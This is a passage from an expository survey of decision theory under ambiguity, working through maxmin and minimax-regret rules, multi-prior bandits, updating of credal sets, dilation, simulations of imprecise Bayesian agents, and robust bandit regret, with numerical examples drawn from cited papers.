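Alpha-maxmin over every belief is less reliable than the table suggests. If we add a third environment in which the second arm pays 0.6, an agent could run the trial and switch permanently to the second arm only if it turns out to pay 0.9. In the third environment, the agent would then earn 0.5 + 0.1x instead of 0.6. But that environment is neither the best case nor the worst, so at the planning stage the agent is indifferent between this plan and one that makes full use of what it learns. A plan that the agent considers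 optimal can therefore leave it with a regret of nearly 0.1 a round forever. The agent would not be indifferent if every distribution in its set gave the third environment some minimum weight.

### Why maxmin can ignore data that cost nothing

The agent risked using the trial on a bad arm. Statisticians have known since Savage's 1951 criticism that maxmin can also lead people to ignore data they already have.

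Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker who chooses what share of a population to move to a new policy. In their main example, the policy maker has estimates of the policy's effects in other countries, with normally distributed noise, and assumes a limit on how much the effect at home can differ from those effects. Even perfect estimates from abroad might then leave it unclear whether the policy helps at home, which economists call partial identification. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal under maxmin, provided that the status quo's worst payoff occurs in a state where the new policy is no improvement.

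The proof resembles the trial example. In states where the new policy is no better, no rule for using the data can beat the status quo. Any rule's worst case is therefore no better than the status quo's lowest payoff across those states. A policy maker who never adopts the new policy achieves that, so the data can't improve the worst case.

Partial identification does not cause the problem. In 2004, the economist Charles Manski found a similar result for a policy whose benefit the data could eventually reveal, and Montiel Olea and colleagues generalize his result.

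The condition on the status quo matters. In the trial example, suppose the safe arm pays 0.5 in the bad environment but only 0.3 in the good one. Staying with it is then worth 0.3 under maxmin, while the trial is still worth 0.5 − 0.3x, so even a maxmin agent that considers every belief possible runs the trial if it takes less than two thirds of the horizon. Montiel Olea and colleagues report that when both the status quo and the new policy could be arbitrarily bad, maxmin typically ranks all ways of using the data equally, including ignoring them.

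The policy maker also cannot reject the rule of always keeping the status quo on the ground that another rule dominates it, meaning that the other rule is always at least as good and sometimes better. The paper shows that with partial identification and normally distributed data, no decision rule is dominated, however odd it is. In the trial example, staying with the safe arm is not dominated either, because it is the better plan if the second arm is bad.

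Minimax regret discourages ignoring the data because the policy maker counts the benefits lost by rejecting a policy that would have worked. In the multi-country example, the optimal rule depends on how far the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country. If this difference is below about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, there is essentially one optimal rule, which is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If the difference is larger, infinitely many rules are optimal, and none is a simple cutoff of this kind. One of them adopts the policy for everyone when the most similar country's estimate is high enough and for no one when it is low enough. Between these limits, it assigns the policy to a share of the population that rises with the estimate. Different optimal rules can recommend quite different shares for the same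 data, which may make the decision awkward to justify.

A second result, from *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026), concerns data of unknown quality. An agent sees n signals and wants to know which of two states is true. Each signal points to the true state with the same probability, unknown to the agent, between one half (useless) and one (conclusive). Before seeing the signals, the agent decides what it will believe after each possible set of them. Under maxmin, it would plan for the worst case, in which the signals are useless, and so ignore them. The paper therefore uses minimax regret, which compares the agent with an "oracle" that knows the signals' quality and updates correctly.

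With even prior odds and one signal, the oracle's probability for the state that the signal favours lies between 1/2 and 1. The agent's regret is the squared distance between its probability and the oracle's, so it minimizes its largest possible regret by choosing the midpoint, 3/4, which limits the regret to 1/16. An agent that ignored the signal would keep its probability at 1/2, and its regret could be as high as 1/4.

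If the signals have a fixed quality and are even slightly informative, this agent eventually learns the state, but more slowly than the oracle. Its error shrinks roughly as exp(−C√n) for some positive constant C, while the oracle's shrinks exponentially in n. In large samples the agent always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence supports, because it allows that the signals may be almost worthless.

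Its worst-case regret over all possible qualities doesn't vanish, because for each n the signal's advantage over a coin toss can be on the order of 1/√n. The levers in the hard bandits also differed by amounts of this size, but average regret vanished there because the small difference is also what the agent loses in each round by pulling the worse lever. In Che and colleagues' model, the true state matters just as much when the signals are nearly useless.

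### Bandits with several priors

In an ordinary bandit, an agent can play optimally by calculating a Gittins index for each arm and pulling the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the sure payoff per round that the agent would consider just as good as trying the arm with the option to quit. Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, shows that this method still works, with a suitably modified index, when an agent has a set of priors and judges by the worst of them.

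The trial example shows how ambiguity lowers such an index. Suppose the trial takes a tenth of the horizon. An expected-utility agent with even odds on the good environment is indifferent about running the trial when the safe arm's payoff is about 0.84. For a maxmin agent whose probability of the good environment ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, that payoff is about 0.57. For a maxmin agent that considers every belief possible, it is 0.2, the second arm's payoff in the bad environment.

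In Li's model, an agent has less reason to experiment with an arm the more ambiguous that arm is, and more reason the more ambiguous the other arms are. Li notes in *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity* that greater risk in an unknown arm, by contrast, typically makes experimenting more attractive, because the agent can keep the arm if it turns out well and drop it otherwise. For an expected-utility agent with even odds, widening the second arm's possible payoffs from 0.2 and 0.9 to 0.1 and 1 raises the value of the trial from 0.7 − 0.15x to 0.75 − 0.2x, for any x below 1. For a maxmin agent facing the original payoffs, widening the range for the chance that the arm is good from 0.1–0.9 to 0.01–0.99 cuts the longest acceptable trial from 14.8 percent of the horizon to about 1.3 percent. Li suggests that ambiguity could explain why people seem to experiment too little with new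 technologies and consumer products.

Calculating the ordinary index for each prior in the set and taking the lowest is simpler, but it gives only an upper bound on the true index, because no plan can guarantee more against the whole set than the best plan could earn under any single prior in it. Li finds a case in which the true index is strictly lower, so an observer cannot always treat an ambiguity-averse experimenter as an ordinary Bayesian with a pessimistic prior. The two values are equal in some simpler problems, including families of arms that vary along one dimension and satisfy certain monotonicity conditions.

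The effect arises under multiplier preferences as well as maxmin. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) gives an agent with multiplier preferences a choice between a familiar arm and an ambiguous one. The agent explores the ambiguous arm only when its belief in that arm is above a cutoff, and the cutoff rises with ambiguity aversion. A separate, unambiguous source of information about the arm raises the cutoff further.

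An agent that experiments less may still value information. Anderson (2012) shows that agents who dislike uncertainty about an arm's average payoff have lower Gittins indexes but will pay more than other agents to be told the average. How much an agent will pay depends on what it would do without the information. Suppose the agent must commit to one arm for the whole horizon unless it first buys the answer, and the safe arm pays 0.25. A maxmin agent with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 would take the second arm, which it values at 0.27. Knowing the answer would raise this to 0.315, so it would pay up to 0.045. An expected-utility agent with even odds would go from 0.55 to 0.575, so it would pay up to 0.025. Both would choose the second arm without the answer, but the maxmin agent pays more for protection against the bad case. If the safe arm pays 0.5, the order reverses, and the maxmin agent would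 pay up to 0.04 while the expected-utility agent would pay up to 0.15. Li likewise finds that the value of information need not rise or fall steadily with ambiguity aversion.

In a laboratory experiment, Anderson asked people for their Gittins indexes in six two-armed bandits and for the most they would pay to learn an arm's true average. The indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and the amounts people would pay were significantly higher than optimal. *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001), an earlier thesis that includes the experiment, reports that risk aversion and a bias toward immediate rewards do not explain this combination. But ambiguity aversion predicts that the errors should change with small changes in the mean and variance of the payoffs, and they did not. The thesis suggests that mental shortcuts also contributed.

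### Do people sample, and does sampling change their attitude?

Georgalos and Hey (2019), in *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, tested a more direct prediction about when people will pay to learn. It comes from a model by Larry Epstein and Shaolin Ji, in which a maxmin agent can bet on a bag known to hold equal numbers of red and blue tokens, or on a bag that favours one colour by a known amount. The agent does not know which colour is favoured, but can watch a noisy signal for as long as it is willing to pay. If its range of priors is wide enough, it buys no information and bets on the known bag. Otherwise it watches until the signal is clear enough and then bets on the biased bag, and the more ambiguity it faces, the longer it watches.

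The experiment had 114 subjects, who each faced 20 such choices for a prize of £10. Information cost 2 or 4 pence per second. Subjects bought it in about 64 percent of the trials, although ordinary Bayesians would have done so almost every time. Forty-five subjects bought information in all 20 trials and 11 never did. When subjects bought none, they chose the known bag 74 percent of the time, which fits the model. Other results fit less well. In 14 percent of the trials in which subjects bought information, they then bet on the known bag, which the model rules out. When the bias was small, they also watched longer at the higher price than at the lower one.

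All these models keep the agent's attitude fixed while its beliefs change. Abdellaoui, Hill, Kemel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning under ambiguity: An experimental investigation*, tested whether the attitude changes too. Subjects bet on an event whose probability depended on the unknown proportion of winning chips in an urn, and the researchers varied how many draws subjects saw before choosing. They asked separately for subjects' beliefs about the urn and for their matching probabilities. A matching probability is the known chance of winning that a subject considers just as good as the ambiguous bet. A gap between the two measures indicates the subject's attitude toward ambiguity.

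As subjects saw more draws, their attitudes moved toward neutrality. The shift appeared both in their raw answers and in estimates from the smooth model. In small samples, it affected preferences about as much as subjects' departures from Bayesian updating did.

An earlier experiment found no such movement. Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, used an urn with 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue balls and told their 63 student subjects only that it held 100 balls. Each student answered 15 pairs of questions. Each question offered two options that paid the same amount if the ball was red, and the two questions in a pair differed only in that amount. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, the student should choose the corresponding option both times. The 31 students in the test group saw a ball drawn after every question,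 30 draws in all, while the 32 in the control group saw none.

The test group learned the proportions fairly well. Its average estimates were 25 percent red, 21 percent yellow and 54 percent blue, while the control group's were close to a third each. Yet the students who saw the draws did not become more consistent. In the control group, violations fell from 22 percent on the first pair to 9 percent on the last. In the test group, they were 32 percent on the first pair and between 35 and 55 percent on the next thirteen, before dropping to 22 percent on the last. Nicholls and colleagues call the result puzzling and have no explanation for it.

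I give more weight to the later experiment on attitudes toward ambiguity because it measured beliefs and willingness to bet separately. A violation of the sure-thing principle can also come from inattention or from the way a person weighs known probabilities, and neither necessarily fades as the urn becomes familiar. Most of the violations in the earlier study were also of the kind it associates with optimism about ambiguity, so they are little help in judging whether evidence makes cautious people less cautious.

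## Fixing how the agent updates and re-plans

An agent that commits to a plan before it starts never has to update its credal set, because the plan lists what to do after each observation. An agent that reconsiders at every step needs an updating rule as well as a decision rule, and under ambiguity its new choice may contradict its old plan. It can then do badly where a committed agent with the same attitude would do well.

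### Three rules for updating a set of priors

An agent with a single prior can apply Bayes' rule. An agent with a set of priors must also decide whether to keep a prior that gave the data low probability. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, uses an urn of red, blue and yellow balls to compare three answers. The credal set contains three priors and all their mixtures. The agent then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow.

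| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of "not yellow" | Red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

One bet pays 10 if the ball is red and another pays 10 if it is blue. Before the news, a maxmin agent values the bet on red at 1 (because of prior C) and the bet on blue at 2 (because of prior B), so it prefers blue.

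Under full Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior. The chance of red now lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and each bet is worth 2.5. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the prior that gave the news the highest probability. Here that is prior A, which makes each bet worth 5.

Kovach's threshold rule lies between these two. The agent keeps a prior if the probability it assigned to the news is at least ρ times the highest probability assigned by any prior. Setting ρ to 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and 1 gives maximum likelihood updating. With ρ = 1/2, the cutoff is 0.45. Prior C falls below it, but a mixture of one tenth A and nine tenths C just meets it, and this mixture puts the chance of red at 0.3. The bet on red is then worth 3 and the bet on blue 2.5, so the agent now prefers red. Epstein and Schneider used a fixed threshold of this kind in their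 model of learning from changing urns.

A higher threshold makes the agent less cautious after the news, but it may give early evidence too much weight. If the agent discards a prior after the first piece of news, that prior cannot return even if later news supports it. Kovach shows that the agent's beliefs can therefore depend on the order in which the same information arrives. Only full Bayesian updating is sure to avoid this dependence on order.

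### When the best plan stops looking best

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives a simple case in which a maxmin agent abandons its own plan. The agent observes X and then predicts Y, where each is either 0 or 1. We can give a correct prediction a utility of 1 and a wrong one a utility of 0. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, but it knows nothing about how Y depends on X.

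Before observing X, the agent's best plan is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. This earns 2/3 in expectation, and no other plan guarantees more. Suppose the agent then sees that X is 0 and updates every prior. Under one distribution in the set, X always equals Y, so Y is certain to be 0. Under another, X is always the opposite of Y, so Y is certain to be 1. The chance that Y is 1 can now be anything from 0 to 1. Either prediction has a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers to toss a coin, which is right half the time. The same happens if X is 1, so the agent gives up 1/6 in expected payoff even though it can foresee all this.

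Statisticians call this widening of the interval dilation. It misleads the agent because the worst distribution after observing X = 0 differs from the worst after observing X = 1. The chances of Y = 1 after the two observations have to average 2/3, so if one observation makes Y = 1 unlikely, the other must make it likely.

If the agent faces this problem every day, and nature can change the relation between X and Y from day to day, the re-planning agent earns 1/2 a day while a committed agent earns 2/3. More data would not shrink the gap, because the agent already knows everything that stays fixed.

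Grünwald and Halpern trace the conflict to two different games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie chooses a distribution from the set before anyone sees X, and the original plan is right both before and after the observation. In the second, the bookie chooses after seeing X and can pick the distribution that is then worst for the agent, so tossing a coin is right at both times. The agent appears inconsistent because it plans for the first game and acts as if it were in the second.

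### Commitment, foresight or a larger set

The simplest remedy is for the agent to stick to its plan. The definition of learnability allows this, since it requires one way of acting that the agent can choose in advance. The drawback is that the agent must give weight to events that can no longer happen. After seeing X = 0, it predicts 1 partly because of how that plan would have done if X had been 1. Kovach cites work by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff that restores consistency for maxmin agents, but their updating rules depend on the agent's past choices and on the options it had. Such an agent also needs a reliable memory. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that an agent that judges whole sequences of decisions has to remember its earlier ones, whereas a standard Bayesian can forget them and still avoid a sure loss.

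An agent that cannot commit to a plan in advance can instead work out what it will want to do after each observation and choose its first step accordingly. In the prediction problem, it foresees that it will toss a coin if it looks at X, so it would give up as much as 1/6 to avoid looking. This foresight doesn't help if the agent has to look.

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider proposed a third remedy, which restricts the set of priors. A set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the observations from one distribution in the set with the beliefs after each observation from any others always gives a distribution in the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, any rule that is optimal after the observation was also optimal in advance. The reverse holds if every distribution gives every possible observation a positive probability. Their theorem covers problems with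 one observation and finitely many values and actions, while Epstein and Schneider's result covers longer sequences. Kovach notes that the three updating rules also agree when the set is rectangular. Any belief about what follows an observation can be combined with the highest available probability for that observation, so discarding the distributions that predicted it poorly doesn't eliminate any of those beliefs.

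Making a set rectangular can throw away knowledge. In the prediction problem, the smallest rectangular set that includes the original one contains every distribution over X and Y. The agent no longer uses the fact that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, so its best plan is worth only 1/2. The agent is now consistent, but it does no better than it would have done without the change.

The effect on learning depends on what the set contains. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads either 20 or 90 percent of the time, and its set contains these two hypotheses and all mixtures of them. The rectangular version lets nature switch coins before every toss, so the agent can learn nothing about the next toss from past ones. If instead every prior in the set gives each coin a probability of at least 0.1, the agent still learns under the rectangular version. Nature can switch between priors from toss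 to toss, but this matters less and less, because after many tosses all the priors give nearly the same forecast.

These problems are part of a wider dispute about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behavior most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They also objected that a set of priors without a useful updating rule can hardly be called a belief. They suggested that people choose the known urn out of a habit that serves them well when someone else could rig the odds.

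Klaus Nehring replied the same year in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. He agreed that existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but held that a rational agent facing ambiguity should look for robust choices, which is different from avoiding ambiguity. Whether a choice is robust depends on the whole decision problem, so such an agent can reasonably violate the usual consistency conditions.

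In the prediction problem, an agent that re-plans and would pay not to see X fits Al-Najjar and Weinstein's description. But the committed agent, which uses the same set and maxmin rule, guarantees itself 2/3 and has no reason to avoid the information. Their objection is therefore stronger against agents that re-plan than against maxmin as a way to choose a policy.

### Why a set with every prior never narrows

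Suppose an agent's set of priors includes every probability from 0 to 1 that an arm is good, and the agent sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the arm is good than if it is bad. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in every prior by 1,000. A prior probability of 1 in 1,001 becomes one half, one of about 1 in a million becomes about 1 in 1,000, and zero stays at zero. Every posterior from 0 to 1 can be reached from some prior in the set, so the posteriors still run from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

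If the set covers only probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence moves the interval to between 0.991 and 0.9999. The earlier condition for learning under maxmin, that every prior assign every environment some minimum probability, has the same effect. Peden and colleagues warn that excluding the ends of the interval is not enough if the remaining priors don't change with evidence. If an agent's most extreme priors put the chance of heads at 0.1 and 0.9 and stay there however the coin lands, the agent also learns nothing.

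How much an agent learns from a set of priors depends on how strongly those priors resist the data. A Beta(a, b) prior over a coin's bias acts like a record of a heads and b tails from imaginary tosses. After h heads in n real tosses, it gives the next toss a chance of heads of (a + h)/(a + b + n). If the set includes every beta distribution, the interval of these chances never narrows, because the set always contains priors whose imaginary tosses far outnumber the real ones. If the set runs only from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), the interval's width is 98/(100 + n), which starts at 0.98, halves after 100 tosses, and falls to 0.02 after 4,800.

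A restricted set represents ignorance less faithfully. Peden and colleagues note that unless the set includes the dogmatic priors, the agent is certain from the start that an endless series of tosses will contain at least one head. The threshold rule lets the agent keep the dogmatic priors until evidence counts against them. In the arm example, an agent that starts with every probability and uses ρ = 1/2 drops all priors below about 0.4995. The remaining priors give the good arm a probability of at least 0.999.

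### How much a wide set slows learning

Several simulations have measured how much worse agents do when they start with a wide but restricted set of priors. In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) compared a standard Bayesian with agents that update a set of priors. In each game, an agent watches four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and may then bet on a fifth. A random price d between 0 and 1 sets the stakes. A bet on heads wins 1 − d or loses d, a bet on tails wins d or loses 1 − d, and abstaining pays nothing. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and agents remember all earlier tosses.

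The standard Bayesian, which starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, earned significantly more on average than the agents with sets of priors, which used nine different decision rules between them. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis add in their summary of the study, *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, that some of these agents matched it for some biases but none ever beat it. The standard Bayesian was also the least likely to make a net loss, because the more cautious agents missed early winnings that would have covered their later losses.

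In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) report how often each agent made each choice. They ran 1,000 tests for each of five coin biases, and their agents with sets of priors used the range from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1). The table gives averages per 1,000 games for a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. An agent that knew this bias would bet on heads whenever the price was below 0.9, which would happen in about 900 of the 1,000 games.

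| Agent | Heads | Tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 1/4 | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 3/4 | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Maxmin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

Among the agents with sets of priors, the one with α = 1/4 earned the most and the maxmin agent earned the least. When the interval is wide, both bets often have a negative worst-case value, so the maxmin agent abstains even though the tosses already favour one of them.

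The results depend heavily on the chosen priors. After h heads in n tosses, an agent with α = 1/4 bets on heads whenever the price is below the midpoint of its interval, (50 + h)/(100 + n). A Bayesian with a Beta(50, 50) prior makes the same choices. The agent does worse than the uniform-prior Bayesian because its priors count as much as 100 imaginary tosses.

The losses are also small. If prices are uniform, an agent that knows the bias is 0.9 expects to earn 410 units over 1,000 games. The widths of the intervals imply that the maxmin agent falls short of this by about 8 units and the agent with α = 1/4 by about 3. More than 90% of each shortfall comes in the first 200 games. The agents in the simulations therefore learn slowly, but their average loss still vanishes. The simulations are easier than a bandit problem in one respect, because the agents see the fifth toss whether or not they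 bet on it.

Changing the updating rule made little difference in most of the tests. Dempster–Shafer theory describes evidence by a lower bound ("belief") and an upper bound ("plausibility") and has its own rule for combining evidence. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, this rule gives a chance of heads between 0.206 and 0.976, while updating every prior gives 0.2 to 0.984. Radzvilas and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost identically under every decision rule.

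Peden and colleagues tested a threshold rule called Alpha Cut, with a threshold of 0.75 and the same starting set. Alpha Cut did no better than updating every prior when the decision rule put weight 1/4 on the worst case. When their agent considers a bet on heads, it raises the lower limit for heads to three quarters of the upper limit. It does the same for tails when it considers a bet on tails. After three heads and one tail, it puts the chance of heads between 0.736 and 0.981 and the chance of tails between 0.721 and 0.962. It would pay 0.6 for each of two tickets, one on heads and one on tails, and so spend 1.2 to win exactly 1.

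Their agent can also stop learning. If it starts with every prior and sees only heads, its interval for the chance of another head jumps to 0.75–1 after the first toss and stays there, whereas a standard Bayesian with a uniform prior puts that chance at about 0.995 after 200 heads. This problem comes from applying the threshold to the forecast for a single toss. If the agent applied it to the probability of the whole record, as in Kovach's rule, 200 heads would eliminate every prior whose updated chance of another head was below 0.998.

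Peden and colleagues report that one kind of agent, the "calibration" agent, did perform about as well as the standard Bayesian when it used a significance level of 0.5 and put weight 1/4 on the worst case. This agent bases its interval on a statistical confidence interval for the coin's bias, so it can start from 0–1 and still learn. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, found that only some combinations of significance level and decision rule do so well, and 0.5 is far higher than scientists would normally accept. Like Alpha Cut, calibration can lead an agent to accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, unless it takes its earlier bets into account.

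### Wrong beliefs that nothing contradicts

In a bandit, the agent's own choices determine what it sees, so a wrong belief can survive because the agent never tests it. In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (2019), Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues study this problem for an agent with smooth preferences. There are finitely many actions, states and outcomes. Each period's state is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, and the agent's actions do not affect the state. The agent updates its second-order belief by Bayes' rule and values the future, but has limited patience. It may be dynamically inconsistent, so it anticipates its later choices when planning and follows a strategy that it never wants to deviate from at a single step.

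Battigalli and colleagues prove that the agent's actions and beliefs converge with probability 1. In the limit, the action is the best for a single period given the agent's belief, and the belief gives probability 1 to distributions that predict the same outcomes for that action as the true distribution. They call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent is right about what its chosen action does but can be wrong about every alternative.

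In the earlier trial example, an agent that stays with the safe arm, which pays 0.5, never finds out whether the risky arm is good (averaging 0.9) or bad (0.2). In a single period, an expected-utility agent prefers the safe arm if it thinks the risky arm has less than a 3/7 chance of being good. An exponential smooth agent with λ = 20 prefers the safe arm if that chance is below about 0.9975. Many more beliefs can therefore keep the ambiguity-averse agent on the safe arm forever. Battigalli and other co-authors proved in an earlier paper that, in general, greater ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of self-confirming actions, because the agent knows the risks of the action it is taking but not those of the alternatives.

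Under special conditions, the set of self-confirming actions is the same for every attitude. Battigalli and colleagues argue that ambiguity aversion can still make the agent more likely to settle on a poor action. When the agent's only feedback is its own payoffs, it can learn only from ambiguous actions, which it dislikes. They call the result a "certainty trap". The agent could leave this trap at any time, unlike the traps that rule out learning altogether.

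The theorem holds the agent's patience fixed, but learnability requires regret to vanish as patience grows. Even an expected-utility agent can fail to learn if it cares too little about the future. The theorem therefore does not show that smooth preferences rule out learning.

### When distrust depends on how well the models fit

An agent may also suspect that none of its models is right. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent whose distrust rises when its models explain the data badly and falls when they explain it well. Each action has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes. The agent has a set of models q and a prior μ over them, which it updates by Bayes' rule. It values an action by averaging multiplier values:

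V(a) = Σ μ(q) · min { E(a, p) + θ · R(p‖q) : all p }

As before, θ measures trust (Lanzani writes 1/λ). The agent lowers θ when a likelihood-ratio test shows that its models fit the record poorly compared with less restricted alternatives. Lanzani assumes that the models vary continuously and that no finite amount of data can rule any of them out.

If one of the models is correct, behavior converges to a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent maximizes expected utility. If all of them are wrong, the outcome depends on how severely the agent judges their failures.

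| How the agent judges its models | Long-run behavior when all the models are wrong |
|---|---|
| Too leniently | maximizes expected utility under the models closest to the truth |
| By a sound statistical standard | if it settles down, uses multiplier preferences around the closest models |
| Too strictly | uses maxmin over all distributions that allow only outcomes that can really occur |

Maxmin therefore arises here from a statistical mistake: the agent treats a few early failures as seriously as it should treat long-run ones. Lanzani shows that only the sound standard has two desirable properties: the agent earns at least its guaranteed minimum even if all its models are wrong, and it has no regret if one of them is right. Having no regret cannot mean that the agent always ends up doing as well as a fully informed one, because a self-confirming equilibrium may leave a better action untested.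 Neither expected utility nor multiplier preferences with a fixed θ have both properties.

An agent that uses the sound standard may never settle on one action. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5 and a risky option pays 1 or nothing, with a 0.55 probability of success under the agent's only model. The agent takes the risky option only when θ is above about 2.5. If the model explains the safe option's results well, the agent's trust in it grows and the agent switches to the risky option. If that option then succeeds much less often than the model predicts, trust falls and the agent returns to the safe one. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain why a central bank might alternate between cautious and aggressive monetary policy.

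## Setting a fair target when some ambiguity never goes away

If nature can keep changing the outcomes within the limits of the true hypothesis, no amount of data will let an agent predict them. We can still judge a learner, but only against a target that an informed agent could reach without foreseeing nature's choices. For an agent that uses maxmin, this target is the worst-case value, which is the best average payoff an agent could guarantee if it knew only the true hypothesis.

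### Regret against the worst-case value

The game between an agent and nature that Kosoy and Pathak describe is a robust bandit, which Kosoy originally called an imprecise bandit. Write h(x) for the credal set that hypothesis h assigns to arm x, and r(x, y) for the reward when arm x produces outcome y. The value of an arm, the value of a hypothesis and the regret over T rounds are then as follows, where E(r, P) is the expected reward under P and V* is the value of the true hypothesis:

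v(x) = min { E(r, P) : P in h(x) }

V = max { v(x) : all arms x }

Regret = T · V* − expected total reward over T rounds

Take the earlier urns in which the coin ball keeps its colour while a new administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw. Each round, the agent bets on black or white and wins one unit if it is right. If the coin ball is black, the chance of a black draw is always between 0.4 and 0.8. Betting on black guarantees 0.4 a round on average and betting on white guarantees 0.2, so the worst-case value is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the coin ball is white, because the colours swap roles.

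A simple learner meets this target. It bets on black until the share of black draws falls below 0.4 by more than chance can explain, then bets on white from then on. If the coin ball is black, the share almost never falls that low, and the learner wins at least 0.4 a round. If the coin ball is white, the learner wins about 0.4 or more a round until it switches, and at least 0.4 afterwards. When nature makes half the draws black, the learner never discovers the colour of the coin ball, but it wins 0.5 a round and would win no more if it knew.

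A learner whose target is low under one hypothesis may still have to do better if a more informative hypothesis is also true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and that a learner with low regret on the whole class must earn about as much as the highest value among the true ones. Suppose the class for the urns also includes the precise hypothesis that every draw is black with probability 0.7. If nature behaves that way, the learner must earn about 0.7 a round.

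### Why hindsight can ask too much

The usual alternative is to compare the learner with the best single action in hindsight. This target is stricter, but it is achievable when there are only a few arms. Algorithms for "adversarial" bandits, such as Exp3, earn a total reward over T rounds that is within order √T of the best fixed arm's, even if the rewards change arbitrarily between rounds. The arm with the best guarantee would have earned at least V* a round, so a learner that comes this close to the best arm in hindsight comes at least as close to the worst-case target.

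The regret of these algorithms grows with the number of arms unless rewards depend on the arm in some regular way. Kosoy's traffic-light example has infinitely many settings, and drivers may suddenly change their habits when the duration of a light crosses some threshold. An algorithm may then learn little from one setting's reward about what a slightly different setting would have earned.

In sequential problems, hindsight can be hopeless even with two actions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied a player who faces an opponent over K episodes of H steps each. The player sees the current state and its own payoff, but not the opponent's actions. The paper proves that in some games, every algorithm has regret of at least the order of

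min( √(2^H · K), K )

against the best fixed policy in hindsight. The proof uses a kind of combination lock. A secret code of H bits stays the same in every episode, and the player gets the higher reward only if it makes the right choice at every step. The right choice depends on both the code and the current state. The opponent also scrambles the states with fresh random bits each episode, so they look like coin tosses whether or not the player has already made a mistake. Only the reward at the end carries information, and the player has to search among 2^H codes as if each were a separate arm.

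With 30 steps there are about a billion codes, so regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until the player has played roughly a billion of them. More computing power would not help, since the player lacks the information. But the worst-case value of this game is not much more than the lower reward, because an opponent that also changed the code at random every episode would leave the player a one-in-a-billion chance of the higher one.

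Appel and Kosoy cite this result as the reason for measuring regret against the worst-case value. Tian and colleagues also measure regret this way, using the game's minimax value, and give an algorithm whose regret grows only like K^(2/3), however many actions the opponent has. The player never learns how the game works, because it cannot see the opponent's moves, but it can still learn to achieve the value the game guarantees.

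### Optimism between hypotheses, pessimism within them

Kosoy and Pathak describe a learner whose method is easy to follow. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it judges possible for each arm, and it plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm for the whole block.
2. Otherwise it finds each arm's lowest reward within the region and plays the arm for which this is highest.
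3. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it. If not, it leaves the region alone.

A version with two arms and no noise shows why this works. Suppose nature can make the left arm pay anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and the right arm anything from 0.5 to 0.6, so the worst-case value is 0.5. The learner tries each arm for a block and sees averages of 0.8 and 0.55. It then acts as if the left arm always pays 0.8, and plays it. When nature lowers the payoff to 0.7, the learner widens the left arm's range but stays, since 0.7 is above 0.55. When nature lowers it to 0.4, the learner moves to the right arm and stays there, because the right arm cannot pay less than 0.5. The learner has fallen below the target in only one block, even though it never finds out that the left arm could have paid 0.3.

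The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, because it assumes that nature can do only what it has already shown it can do. The region therefore tends to be too small, which makes each arm's worst case look better than it is. Within the region, the learner is still a strict maxmin agent and values each arm by its lowest reward. Nature can exploit the optimism only by producing an outcome outside the region, which shows the learner that the region was too small.

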